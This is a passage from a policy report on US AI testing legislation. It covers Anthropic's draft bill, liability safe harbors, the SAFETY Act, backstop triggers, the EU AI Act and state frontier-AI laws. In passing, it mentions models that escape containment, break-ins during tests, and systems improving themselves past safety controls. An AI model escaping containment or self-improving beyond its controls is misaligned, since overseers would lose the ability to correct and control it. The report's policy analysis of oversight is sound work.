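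Anthropic's draft would also make a dangerous model hard to stop. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue an order first and defend it in court later. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, making its own detailed case that the model was risky. The judges would decide "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require them to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

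Both the draft and the July FRONTIER Act would preempt the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models, but not laws on matters such as child safety. Anthropic's version would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A federal court order would then be almost the only way to suspend one.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. His response is closer to a concession than a defense. A better defense is that the government had banned Anthropic's newest models a few months earlier without a clear procedure, so the company has good reason to want a judge involved before officials can do it again. Hashim also credits the draft with better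 provisions on companies' security than the FRONTIER Act, and with ways of dealing with models that escape containment and with automated AI research.

But the limits on officials would protect every developer, including reckless ones. And the reason for wanting a judge involved doesn't explain why the Commerce Department should never be able to set a standard. Six weeks later, Amodei's essay called for giving the government power to block models and leaving states free to go further in most areas, so the October draft is a poor guide to what Anthropic wants now. It does suggest that even a company that asks for regulation may propose a law that would be hard to strengthen.

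The strongest bills before Congress in December, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft, would instead leave stronger state laws in place. A weak or late federal program would therefore neither prevent states from acting nor leave the public without binding rules. Developers would have to comply with several sets of rules, however, which supporters of preemption want to avoid.

### When a program displaces a rule

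The clearest case of a voluntary program displacing a binding rule remains the pledge on automatic emergency braking. Regulators had the power to write a rule, but they refused a petition for one and cited the pledge, which nearly all carmakers had already signed.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is a more ambiguous case. The industry's trade association created it partly to head off new regulation after toxic gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. According to a 1990 account that Maxwell and colleagues cite, Union Carbide used the program as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. This shows how a company can use a voluntary program to argue against stricter practices, but the account doesn't identify a law that would otherwise have passed.

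Voluntary action can also help strengthen binding rules. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol, an international agreement, called for halving production of CFCs, the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer. The next year DuPont, the largest producer, volunteered to stop making them. In 1990 governments tightened the agreement to require a complete phase-out, and many observers gave DuPont's decision much of the credit because it suggested that substitutes were affordable. DuPont was also ahead in developing those substitutes, so it gained most from a rule that forced its competitors to switch.

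According to the Cato Institute article, an industry that acts together is usually trying to keep regulation away. But a single company that acts before its rivals may want regulation, because the rule would burden them more. For example, the American aluminum company Alcoa supported a mandatory climate law after cutting its emissions by 22.5 percent, and it wanted the law to count those cuts.

AI has elements of both. Six leading companies signed the September accord together, which resembles the carmakers' pledge. But they disagree about whether a law should follow, and Anthropic has said publicly that it should. A divided industry will find it harder to argue that voluntary measures make a law unnecessary. Congress has also kept producing stronger bills since the accord, although the year's break-ins and resignations may have increased demand for a law by more than any voluntary program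 could reduce it.

The coming year should provide better evidence. If lawmakers who had supported compulsory testing withdraw their support and cite the accord or the institute's agreements as the reason, the voluntary programs have probably weakened demand for binding rules. If they withdraw over cost, a veto or state preemption, the programs are probably not the cause. Lobbying records and testimony will show whether companies cite their participation to oppose a mandate or to argue that one is practical.

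Researchers could test public opinion more directly by randomly dividing a national sample into three groups and asking everyone about compulsory testing. Before answering, the first group would hear nothing about the voluntary programs, the second would learn about the accord and the testing agreements, and the third would also learn that companies may leave without penalty. If support was lower in the second group than in the first, and higher again in the third, the carbon experiments would be a good guide to public opinion on AI testing.

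If the bills advance in 2027 and developers give the institute earlier or fuller access, the threat of law is probably driving their cooperation. If the bills fail and developers reduce that access, lawmakers will have learned that they can't count on voluntary testing once the prospect of a mandate is gone.

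## Liability protection and other incentives to take part

A developer will volunteer for testing only if it expects to gain more than it loses. It may gain government contracts, help from government experts and goodwill in Washington. But it bears the cost of the testing, and a bad finding could hurt its business. Lawmakers who want more companies to volunteer can offer more incentives, the most valuable of which is protection from lawsuits. However, the threat of lawsuits is also one of a developer's main reasons to be careful.

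### Who joins and who stays out

A developer takes part if

*L* + *B* > *T* + *fH*

Here *L* is the fall in its expected liability, *B* is the value of the other benefits, *T* is the cost of testing, *f* is the chance of a bad finding, and *H* is its loss from that finding. The loss could come from a delayed release, bad publicity or a document that a victim's lawyer later shows to a jury.

Suppose Congress capped any participating developer's liability for a disaster at $1 billion. The table applies the condition to three invented companies, each with one new model.

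| | Careful large company | Careless large company | Careless start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model causes a disaster | 0.1 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Most it could pay without the cap | $20 billion | $20 billion | $500 million |
| Value of the cap (*L*) | $19 million | $95 million | Nothing |
| Other benefits (*B*) | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost of testing (*T*) | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
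| Chance of a bad finding (*f*) | 5 percent | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| Cost of a bad finding (*H*) | $200 million | $200 million | $50 million |
| Net gain from taking part | $14 million | −$20 million | −$25 million |

The careful company joins because of the cap, without which taking part would have left it $5 million worse off. The cap is worth five times as much to the careless large company, but that company stays out because the test would probably expose problems with its model. The cap is worth nothing to the start-up, which would go bankrupt long before it paid $1 billion. The cap therefore attracts the company that the government least needs to examine.

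An easier test would worsen these incentives, because a weak test combined with a generous liability cap is most attractive to large companies with dangerous models. If the chance of a bad finding fell to 30 percent, the careless large company would gain $40 million by joining. It would still gain $11.5 million if Congress limited the cap to developers with clean results.

The cap is also an expensive way to recruit the careful company, which would take part for slightly more than $5 million. The government could instead cover the cost of testing and pay the company a little extra, and victims would keep their full right to compensation.

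Five leading developers signed agreements with the institute without any liability protection. That makes sense if *H* is small, as it is when results stay private and nobody has to delay a release. Staying out may also be risky. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in August 2026 that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria, and a company might hope to avoid this by cooperating. But Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for compulsory vetting, points out that participants can leave if taking part stops being worthwhile. If the institute started publishing damaging results, *H* would rise, and some companies might ask for protection in return for staying.

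### The SAFETY Act

The United States already has a large program that offers companies liability protection in exchange for a government review. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, lawmakers worried that companies would not sell security technology if one failure during an attack could bankrupt them. The U.S. Congress' *SAFETY Act* (2002) lets the Department of Homeland Security give liability protection to sellers of antiterrorism products and services, including software.

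The act has two levels of protection. "Designation" limits what the seller can owe after a terrorist attack to the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry, rules out punitive damages, and sends all the lawsuits to federal court. "Certification" adds a presumption that the seller can use the government contractor defense, which normally protects companies that build what the government ordered. That defense can defeat claims of bad design altogether. Victims can overcome the presumption only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in what the seller told the department.

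The review goes through these steps, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006):

1. The seller applies, with evidence that its technology works and details of its insurance.
2. Within 30 days, the department tells the seller whether the application is complete.
3. The department then has 90 days to approve it, reject it or ask for more information. It can take another 45 days without giving a reason.
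4. An approval lasts five to eight years, and the seller can apply to renew it. The protection continues indefinitely for anything sold during that time.
5. If the seller reports a major change to the product and the department does nothing for 60 days, the change counts as approved.

The program mostly reviews documents. The Department of Homeland Security's *FAQs* say that the program's office does not accept samples of the technology, that applicants have to supply the data, and that the office has adopted no standards for judging them. Reviewers can consult outside experts and independent test results, but an AI program modeled on this one would give the government much less information than it gets from testing models itself.

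Sellers were slow to apply. The department approved six technologies in the first 16 months and another 68 in the next 14, after it had simplified the process. The slow start suggests that a simple application can matter as much as a generous reward. An article from the Federal Bar Association (2008) still called the program's history "uneven at best" and said the government was struggling to get companies to take part. Approvals later passed 1,000, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS OKs 1,000th Anti-Terrorism Product Under SAFETY Act*. In 2025 the department approved 75, and most of the stadiums for the 2026 World Cup had protection, according to UAS Vision's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate*.

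The best-known attempt to use the act in court began after a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in October 2017. MGM Resorts, which owned the venue, sued hundreds of survivors and victims' relatives in 2018, asking federal judges to declare that it was not liable to them. The Columbian's *MGM Resorts turns to never-tested law to avoid long litigation* reported that no court had ever tested the act. MGM, which had no approval of its own, relied on its security contractor's certification, because the department's rules also protect a seller's customers.

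The act covers only events that the secretary of homeland security determines to be terrorism. The department said the secretary had made no such finding about the shooting, Pollstar reported. MGM argued that the law was broad enough to cover a mass shooting with no known motive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors* (2018). The company later settled with the victims for up to $800 million, and no court decided whether the act applied.

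An AI safe harbor would raise the same questions about who is covered and for which events. If it also covered a developer's customers, a bank or hospital that used a tested model recklessly might claim protection based on a test it had no part in.

### A defense for following a standard

States have tried a lighter form of protection. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business that loses customers' data can defend itself against some lawsuits by proving that its written security program followed a recognized standard, such as NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework. When NIST revises the framework, the business has a year to update its program. Ohio does not inspect businesses beforehand, so a business has to prove in court, after the breach, that its program qualified.

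The Ohio law gives a voluntary standard some legal weight without a regulator, and it does not limit what a business pays if the defense fails. A state could treat NIST's guidance on AI testing the same way, but doing so would mainly encourage developers to document that they had followed the guidance, and would not give government testers access to any models.

In its original form, SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have had the state license private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers could have used the certificate as a defense in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Ball (2025) proposed a similar system, in which developers could choose to be certified by private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

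Treating misuse differently from a developer's own mistakes is reasonable, since no company can control every customer. However, misuse includes some of the worst dangers that governments test for, such as a customer getting help with a biological weapon. Ball's exchange would reduce the developer's liability in those cases, so the certificate would have to be very reliable.

### Contracts and secrets

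The government can also reward participation without limiting anyone's right to sue. Cloud computing companies already go through a federal security review called FedRAMP because agencies generally can't use their services otherwise. Agencies could similarly prefer AI models that the institute has tested. The SAFETY Act's rules link purchasing to liability protection by letting an agency that is planning a purchase ask for a faster liability review for the winning company.

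AI companies seem to want the government as a customer. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their products for $1, so they evidently value the relationship for more than the immediate revenue. The incentive is weak for a developer that sells mostly to consumers. Agencies might also have to refuse the best model on the market.

Classified expertise is harder for a developer to get elsewhere. A company that wants its model to refuse dangerous questions about nuclear weapons has to know which questions are dangerous, and much of that information is secret. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had worked with the federal nuclear security agency on a filter that separated worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early tests. Help of this kind raises *B* without weakening anyone's legal rights, but it is most useful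 to companies that intend to fix what they find, and a careless developer may not want it.

### Who pays the verifiers

The Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, would require large developers to hire independent verification organizations. It uses liability protection to attract these private auditors. Each auditor would propose its own tests when applying to the institute for a license.

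Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) called private organizations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, gives a different reason for using them, that the necessary tests don't exist yet and need to be developed quickly. Competing auditors might develop them faster than one small office could.

The draft provides no public money for the audits, so each developer would pay the auditor it chose. The best evidence on how this affects auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories traditionally hired and paid their own environmental auditors. Esther Duflo and three colleagues persuaded the regulator to try a new system at a randomly chosen group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had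 some of their readings checked. Their 2013 study found that under the old system auditors reported 7 percent of factories over the limit for particle pollution, when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

Gujarat's regulator had weaker institutions behind it than an American one would, and measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI model. The difficulty of judging a model should worry the draft's supporters, because an auditor with more room for judgment can favor a client without falsifying data.

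As safeguards, the U.S. House of Representatives draft would require auditors to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry. The director would have to revoke an auditor's license if models the auditor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophe. Obernolte's later bill, the U.S. House of Representatives FRONTIER Act, would also require a yearly report from Congress's own auditors on whether the private auditors were independent. Under the same bill, payment for a separate audit of whether developers follow their published safety plans could not depend on the result.

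These rules would stop an obvious bribe, but a developer could still replace a strict auditor when the contract ended. The June draft already lets the institute collect fees from large developers to cover its own costs. Congress could expand that fund to pay for the audits and have the institute assign the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

Both bills would also protect auditors from lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, which by definition would exclude anything an auditor did in line with the government's rules. Without some protection, few small firms would take on audits, because the damages from a catastrophe could far exceed their assets. But an auditor that was only careless would at worst lose its license, and it would be working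 for the company whose model it assessed.

The June draft gives developers no matching protection. It would leave people's right to sue under state common law untouched.

### Cars and medical devices

American law already takes two very different approaches to whether injured customers can still sue a company that satisfies a safety regulator.

Under the 1966 vehicle safety act, meeting a federal standard generally does not exempt a carmaker from liability under common law. A jury can still decide that a car that met the standard was unreasonably dangerous. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim over a car without an airbag, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. Outside such cases, the risk of liability gives carmakers a reason to exceed the standard.

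Patients injured by the riskiest medical devices mostly cannot sue the maker if the FDA approved the device before it went on sale. In 1996 a balloon catheter with this approval burst inside Charles Riegel's artery during surgery, and he sued its maker, Medtronic. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that a federal law barred his main claims. That law stops states from adding safety requirements to the federal ones, and the Court treated a jury's verdict against an approved design as such a requirement. Patients can still sue if the company broke the federal rules.

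The Court's decision depended on how thoroughly the agency had examined the device. Reviewers spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for this kind of approval, but only about 20 hours on a device that qualified for an easier route because it resembled one already on sale. The Court had earlier let patients sue over a device that took the easier route, in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), because the agency had found only that it resembled an older device and had never decided that it was safe.

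Voluntary AI testing is much closer to the easier route, because the institute does not declare a model safe. Under the reasoning in these cases, such a test gives a developer little or no protection. A developer that wanted protection like Medtronic's would have to accept a similar kind of approval. Even that has a drawback, because reviewers miss things. In 2009 a federal judge relied on *Riegel* to dismiss hundreds of patients' claims over an implanted defibrillator wire, which Medtronic had already withdrawn from sale.

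### What a safe harbor gives away

Critics of safe harbors argue that liability already achieves much of what a mandate is meant to achieve. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on that group's work, argues that liability "scales automatically with the risk" and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which often know best what would work. Unlike a fixed rule, expected damages rise as models become more dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a related point about OpenAI's proposed law, which would include no blanket safe harbor and would rely on liability for severe harm to give its other duties force.

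The Future of Life Institute's model bill (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable, so they would have to pay for the harm the bill covers even if they had been careful. It would also cancel contracts that shift the cost to someone else. Strict liability increases *L* in the condition above for any developer that could escape part of that liability by volunteering. A threat of heavy liability and an offer of relief can therefore work together, provided the threat comes first.

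Offering liability protection in return for voluntary testing could also make it harder for Congress to require testing later. A company that faces lawsuits under the laws of 50 states has good reason to want one federal statute, and may accept compulsory testing to get it. If Congress has already granted the protection, it has less to offer. With nuclear power, Congress combined protection with compulsory regulation. When it limited the industry's liability in 1957, reactor operators already needed a federal license.

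Supporters of liability protection can argue that the threat of lawsuits puts less pressure on developers than it seems to, because no major AI catastrophe has tested the law and lawsuits are a poor remedy for harm on that scale. Limiting an uncertain right to sue could be worthwhile if it let testers examine models they would otherwise never see. Data from the tests might also help Congress write a better mandate.

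That reply depends on what information the government gets and whether it may use it. If a company gave the institute information about an activity, the June draft would bar any government from using that information to regulate the activity. This makes sharing safer for companies, but if a similar clause came with a safe harbor, the public would give up compensation in exchange for evidence that regulators could not act on. It is also unclear whether the clause covers the audit reports, which other parts of the draft allow officials to use for enforcement.

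Critics of a safe harbor have the better argument in the United States in late 2026. Most leading developers already let the institute test their models before release, so a safe harbor for that testing would mostly reward them for what they already do. It would be easier to justify in exchange for something new, such as access to models they use internally or permission to publish the results.

### Terms that keep the pressure

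A short term is the simplest safeguard. According to the Department of Homeland Security, most SAFETY Act designations last five years, and those for technology still in testing last three. Either is far too long for a frontier model. An AI safe harbor could cover one version of one model for perhaps a year and end sooner if the developer changed the model substantially. Applications would not be approved automatically if the government failed to respond. Congress would also have to let the whole program expire. It passed the nuclear liability limit as a ten-year measure and has kept renewing it, most recently until 2065.

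Protection can also depend on disclosure. The RISE Act, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Senate, would protect AI developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In exchange, developers would have to publish how they trained and evaluated each product, along with its known failure modes. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reported that developers would have to update the disclosures within 30 days of finding a new flaw, and would lose protection if they missed the deadline or acted recklessly. The bill does not call for government testing, but lawmakers could also make protection depend on disclosing test results and incident reports.

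A narrower approach protects only the act of sharing. The June draft would renew a law that lets companies exchange information about hacking threats without liability or antitrust concerns, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If an AI law did the same for safety data, a developer could give the institute a worrying result without being sued for handing it over, but it would still be liable if the model hurt someone.

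The most important exclusion is for known risks. If testers find that a model helps users make a nerve agent, and the developer releases it without fixing the problem, the safe harbor should not apply to a resulting attack. But on its own, this exclusion would give developers a reason to cut back their own research so that nobody could prove what they knew. The law would also have to exclude faults that a reasonable test would have found, and a court would have to decide what a reasonable test was.

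## Clauses that turn a voluntary code into a binding duty

Lawmakers can also get companies to take part in testing by threatening them with binding rules. A backstop trigger is a clause that imposes such rules if a voluntary scheme misses a stated target or deadline. Its drafters have to settle what to measure, who measures it, who decides whether companies have fallen short, what happens if nobody decides, and when each step takes place.

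American appliance law and a European pledge on car emissions both set clear targets and dates, but officials could let the dates pass without acting.

### American appliances

In 1975, after the Arab oil embargo, Congress passed an energy act that covered 13 household appliances. A federal appeals court later described how the scheme worked, in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Herrington* (1985):

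1. The government wrote an official test of each appliance's energy use, and manufacturers had to put the results on labels.
2. Officials set voluntary targets. For ten priority products, models built in 1980 had to be at least 20 percent more efficient overall than those built in 1972.
3. If officials determined that manufacturers would probably miss a target, they had to begin proceedings for a mandatory standard.
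4. They had to issue the standard if they found that greater efficiency was feasible and worth its cost, and that buyers reading the labels would not bring it about anyway.

An official who disliked standards could therefore predict that manufacturers would meet the target, find that a standard would cost too much, or conclude that the labels were enough.

Nobody found out whether this trigger worked, because in 1978 Congress dropped the targets and ordered the Energy Department to issue standards. President Carter's 1977 energy plan had criticized the act for allowing mandatory standards "only after long delays". Nadel and Goldstein (1996), in *Appliance and Equipment Efficiency Standards*, give the states much of the credit for the change. California and others had started setting their own binding standards before anyone could judge the voluntary targets.

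The 1978 law still excused the department from setting a standard that would not save a "significant" amount of energy. The department proposed standards for eight products in June 1980 and had until January 2, 1981, to finish them. It missed the deadline and suspended the work that month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy Efficiency Standards for Appliances*. The new Reagan administration wanted Congress to repeal the program. When Congress did not, the department decided in 1982 and 1983 that none of the eight products needed a standard. It predicted that the market would save a lot of energy without standards and compared that with the savings under weak standards. It then called the difference insignificant under a new definition. By law, its decision also displaced the states' standards, so manufacturers faced no efficiency rule for these products.

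The appeals court struck the decisions down in 1985, but the department still had to write the standards. California had adopted strict standards for refrigerators and central air conditioners, and by 1986 five more states had standards for at least one product. These state laws led the manufacturers to offer to negotiate national standards with the Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental group that had sued, in return for stronger preemption of state law. Congress adopted the deal almost unchanged in 1987. Hodges (2011), in *Appliances, Lighting, Computers, Data Centers, and Computer Servers*, gives much the same account of these years as Nadel and Goldstein. Hodges had represented manufacturers in the lawsuit and Goldstein worked for the group that brought it, so their agreement makes the account more credible.

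Binding national standards thus took 12 years. The official tests outlasted the targets, since U.S. Congress' *National Appliance Energy Conservation Act of 1987* (1987) defines its standards by the test procedures that the 1975 act had called for. This supports the stepping-stone argument and is good evidence for developing test methods early. However, the binding standards came about mainly because of pressure from the states, so they are poor evidence for the trigger.

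### The carmakers' pledge

In the mid-1990s, European environment ministers wanted new cars to emit an average of 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer. In 1997 ACEA, the European carmakers' association, offered 155 grams by 2005. The European Commission dismissed this as business as usual and threatened to legislate. *Beyond Voluntary* (Milor, 2025) uses the archives of the French carmaker PSA to show how well the threat worked. Carmakers were afraid of the European Parliament, which had talked of 90 grams, and in March 1998 they offered 140 grams by 2008. Their first offer would have cut emissions by 9.5 percent from the 1995 level, and the final one promised 25 percent.

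The improvement was larger than the difference between the two figures, because the carmakers had made their first offer under an old test that gave lower readings. Their 155 grams was equivalent to 169 under the new test. A trigger based on AI test scores would have the same problem, because old and new scores would not be directly comparable each time evaluators improved a test.

The pressure on carmakers weakened once they had signed. The target applied to the average of all ACEA members' cars, and the association reported no figures for individual companies, so nobody could tell which ones were falling behind. The industry supplied the data until the Commission brought in the European Environment Agency in 2000. No binding rule would take effect automatically if carmakers missed the target.

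The pledge included a checkpoint of 165 to 170 grams by 2003, according to DieselNet's *EU*. This was too easy, because a straight line from 186 grams in 1995 to 140 in 2008 passes through about 158 in 2003. In 2005 the campaign group Transport & Environment put the reduction so far at 11.8 percent, to about 164 grams. The carmakers could therefore say they were on schedule after making less than half of the promised cut.

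Years before the deadline, Just Auto's *Belgium cars won't make 08 CO2 goal* reported a Commission source as saying that carmakers would miss their 2008 CO2 target and that it was "politically incorrect to say it". New cars averaged about 154 grams per kilometre in 2008. The EU then adopted a binding limit of 130 grams, which applied to 65 percent of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015, according to the IEA's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*.

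In this case, the voluntary pledge led to a mandate. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) says that recognition of the pledge's failure inspired the binding targets. But the limit did not apply in full until seven years after the deadline the carmakers had missed. The EU could move faster when it wanted to. In 2003, a directive replaced its 2001 agreement with carmakers on pedestrian safety.

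### Australia's online safety codes

Australia gave its online safety regulator the power to write binding rules before industry started drafting voluntary ones. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the eSafety Commissioner first has to ask industry associations for codes on illegal and harmful material. If she is satisfied that a code provides "appropriate community safeguards", she can register it, which makes it enforceable. If she isn't, she can write her own standard, subject to scrutiny by parliament.

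The commissioner soon used this power. Industry submitted eight codes in March 2023, and she registered five of them that June. She refused two, one for messaging, email and online games and the other for a broad category that includes most websites and online file storage. She let search engine companies revise their code because the first version did not cover generative AI, and she later registered the new version. The two standards that replaced the refused codes took effect in December 2024, about 19 months after the refusal.

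The next round of codes covered pornography and other material unsuitable for children. The eSafety Commissioner accepted three codes in June 2025 and demanded further commitments on others, including those for AI systems, Everingham reports in *eSafety Commissioner to register three adult content codes*. She registered the rest that September, and they took effect in March 2026, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards*. Industry may have conceded more the second time because she had already shown that she would write a standard if she had to.

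This kind of co-regulation doesn't need a numerical target, because the regulator judges the code before it takes effect. But the code's strength then depends on her judgment. A commissioner who wanted to please the industry could register a weak code, because the term "appropriate" is so vague.

### Europe's code for AI models

The EU AI Act pairs a voluntary code of practice with binding legal duties. Since August 2, 2025, these duties have applied to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

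A company that signs the code can use it to show that it is obeying the law, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act European Commission publishes general purpose AI code of practice*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI all signed. Meta refused, and ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes Meta's complaint that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta still has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them, whereas a developer that refuses an agreement with the American institute has no such duties.

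As enacted in 2024, Article 56 of the act also set a deadline of May 2, 2025, for a code. If none was ready by August 2, or if the Commission's AI Office found the code inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules. The drafters missed the May date but finished three weeks before the August one. The threat of imposed rules may have helped, though the article did not require the Commission to act.

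Enforcement began a year later, on August 2, 2026. The European Commission can now demand information, get access to a model for evaluation, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks and use these powers when talks aren't enough.

The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the office did so after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. American legislators who wanted the same information could only request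 it by letter.

Whether the law covers the break-ins is less clear. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies. The act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the act applies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, the European mandate has a gap similar to the one in American voluntary testing, which is weakest for models that companies haven't released.

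The EU also shows the risk of making evaluation mandatory before the testers are in place. In November 2026, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

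### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large AI developers to write and publish a safety framework and to follow it. This requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If a developer commits in its framework to a biological risk test before every release and then skips one, it has broken state law, even though no official chose the test. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

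Letting each company write and update its own framework avoids the problem of writing a test into law. But a company can promise very little, and it can weaken its framework later as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law works best when customers, journalists and legislators read the frameworks and embarrass companies whose promises are vague.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's SB 53 as a way to produce evidence. The law lets companies design their own precautions while they disclose information that could support better rules later. The report concedes that California still needs to get better at evaluating models and hasn't settled how detailed the frameworks should be. These are large gaps for an approach that depends on verification. Without outside evaluators, officials can check whether a company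 published a test result more easily than whether the result is right.

New York's RAISE Act uses much the same rules as California's law, but it adds an oversight office and requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, where California generally allows 15 days. Illinois legislators sent a third such bill to their governor in June 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois bill adds audits. Congress could still preempt all three, but the GW Regulatory Studies Center finds that together they move American regulation toward something comparable to the EU's AI Act.

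State law could also strengthen voluntary federal testing without any action by Congress. If a developer promised in its framework to give the institute every new model 30 days before release, California could penalize it for breaking that promise. The developer could still delete the promise, but it would have to do so publicly and explain why.

### A trigger for the institute

Congress could go further and make access compulsory for any developer that stops cooperating. The draft below is an illustration, and its numbers are debatable.

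| Part | Draft clause | How a company or official could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Train a capable model with slightly less computing power |
| Measure | Whether the institute received each new model, with safeguards removed, at least 30 days before release | Call a new model an update to an old one |
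| Target | Every new model, with one late delivery allowed each year | Be late with the most dangerous model |
| Count | By January 31, the institute publishes a list showing each company's record for the past year, and the GAO audits it | Stop the institute from publishing the list |
| Default | If a company has missed the target, its duty to give access starts on April 1. If there is no list, the duty starts for every covered company | Persuade Congress to postpone the date |
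| Penalty | For three years, $10 million for each day by which access falls short of 30 days | Pay the fine and release the model |

The draft measures access because anyone can check a delivery date. A trigger based on how dangerous the models were would invite disputes over whether the tests were reliable.

It also counts each company separately, unlike the European carmakers' pledge. Suppose six developers release 24 models in a year, and the law sets an industry-wide target of access to 90 percent of them. If one developer refuses to share its two models and the rest share everything, the government gets access to 22 of the 24, or about 92 percent. The industry meets the target even though the government has tested neither of that developer's models.

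A company's refusal makes testing mandatory only for that company. If one refusal bound the whole industry, a developer that wanted a mandate could create one by withholding a single model from testing.

The size of the penalty matters because releasing a model early is worth so much. Suppose a company would earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model 30 days early. The minimum fine in S. 2938 is $1 million a day, so skipping the full 30 days would cost $30 million, and the company would probably pay. A fine of $10 million a day would total $300 million, which is more than the company would gain.

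The draft's most unusual provision puts companies under the duty if the list of deliveries is not published. The White House could stop the list as easily as it stopped the institute's model reports, but under this provision an administration that wanted to protect companies from the duty would have to publish it. Companies that had cooperated fully could fairly complain if officials' silence put them under a legal duty, so the duty should end for them as soon as the institute publishes a list that clears them.

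The institute has to do the counting because Congress can't let the GAO decide when the duty starts. In 1985 Congress passed a law that cut spending automatically when the deficit exceeded a target, and it gave the head of the GAO the final word on the cuts. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), because Congress can remove the GAO's head and so can't give that person executive power. The GAO could check the institute's list and publish any errors, but its audit couldn't start the duty.

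A company could have a perfect record and still give the institute very little, for example by delivering its model on time but keeping its engineers away from the testers. The institute might also receive all 24 models but have enough staff to test only six, so the list should show how many evaluations the institute finished.

Officials could still decline to enforce the duty after it took effect, as happened with the TikTok law. Even if state attorneys general could sue instead, courts are slow. The Natural Resources Defense Council first sued over the missing appliance standards in October 1981 and won its case against the department's refusal in July 1985. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

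Congress could also postpone the April date at any time. The EU recently postponed another part of the AI Act, moving the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Developers that expected a postponement would have less reason to cooperate, and they would have a year to lobby for one before the first list appeared.

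## Should safety advocates codify the institute or press for mandates?

AI safety groups have few lobbyists, and a senator who agrees to push one AI bill in a session probably won't push two. Groups that want compulsory testing have to decide how to divide their effort between S. 3952, which would only put the institute into statute, and bills that would require developers to submit to testing. In December 2026 their best choice is probably a binding bill that also establishes and funds the institute. A bill that only codifies the institute is worth supporting if it takes little of their effort and leaves state laws in place.

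### Why the sponsors and groups changed position

Senator Maria Cantwell co-sponsored S. 3952 in February, and on October 7 she published a framework for federal standards, continuous testing and audits. Systems that showed dangerous abilities, or that could improve themselves past their safety controls, would get stricter review. The standards would also have to address open-source models. Developers would have to disclose risks and report incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement". The framework has no legislative text yet, but an aide told Roll Call that penalties could be civil or criminal.

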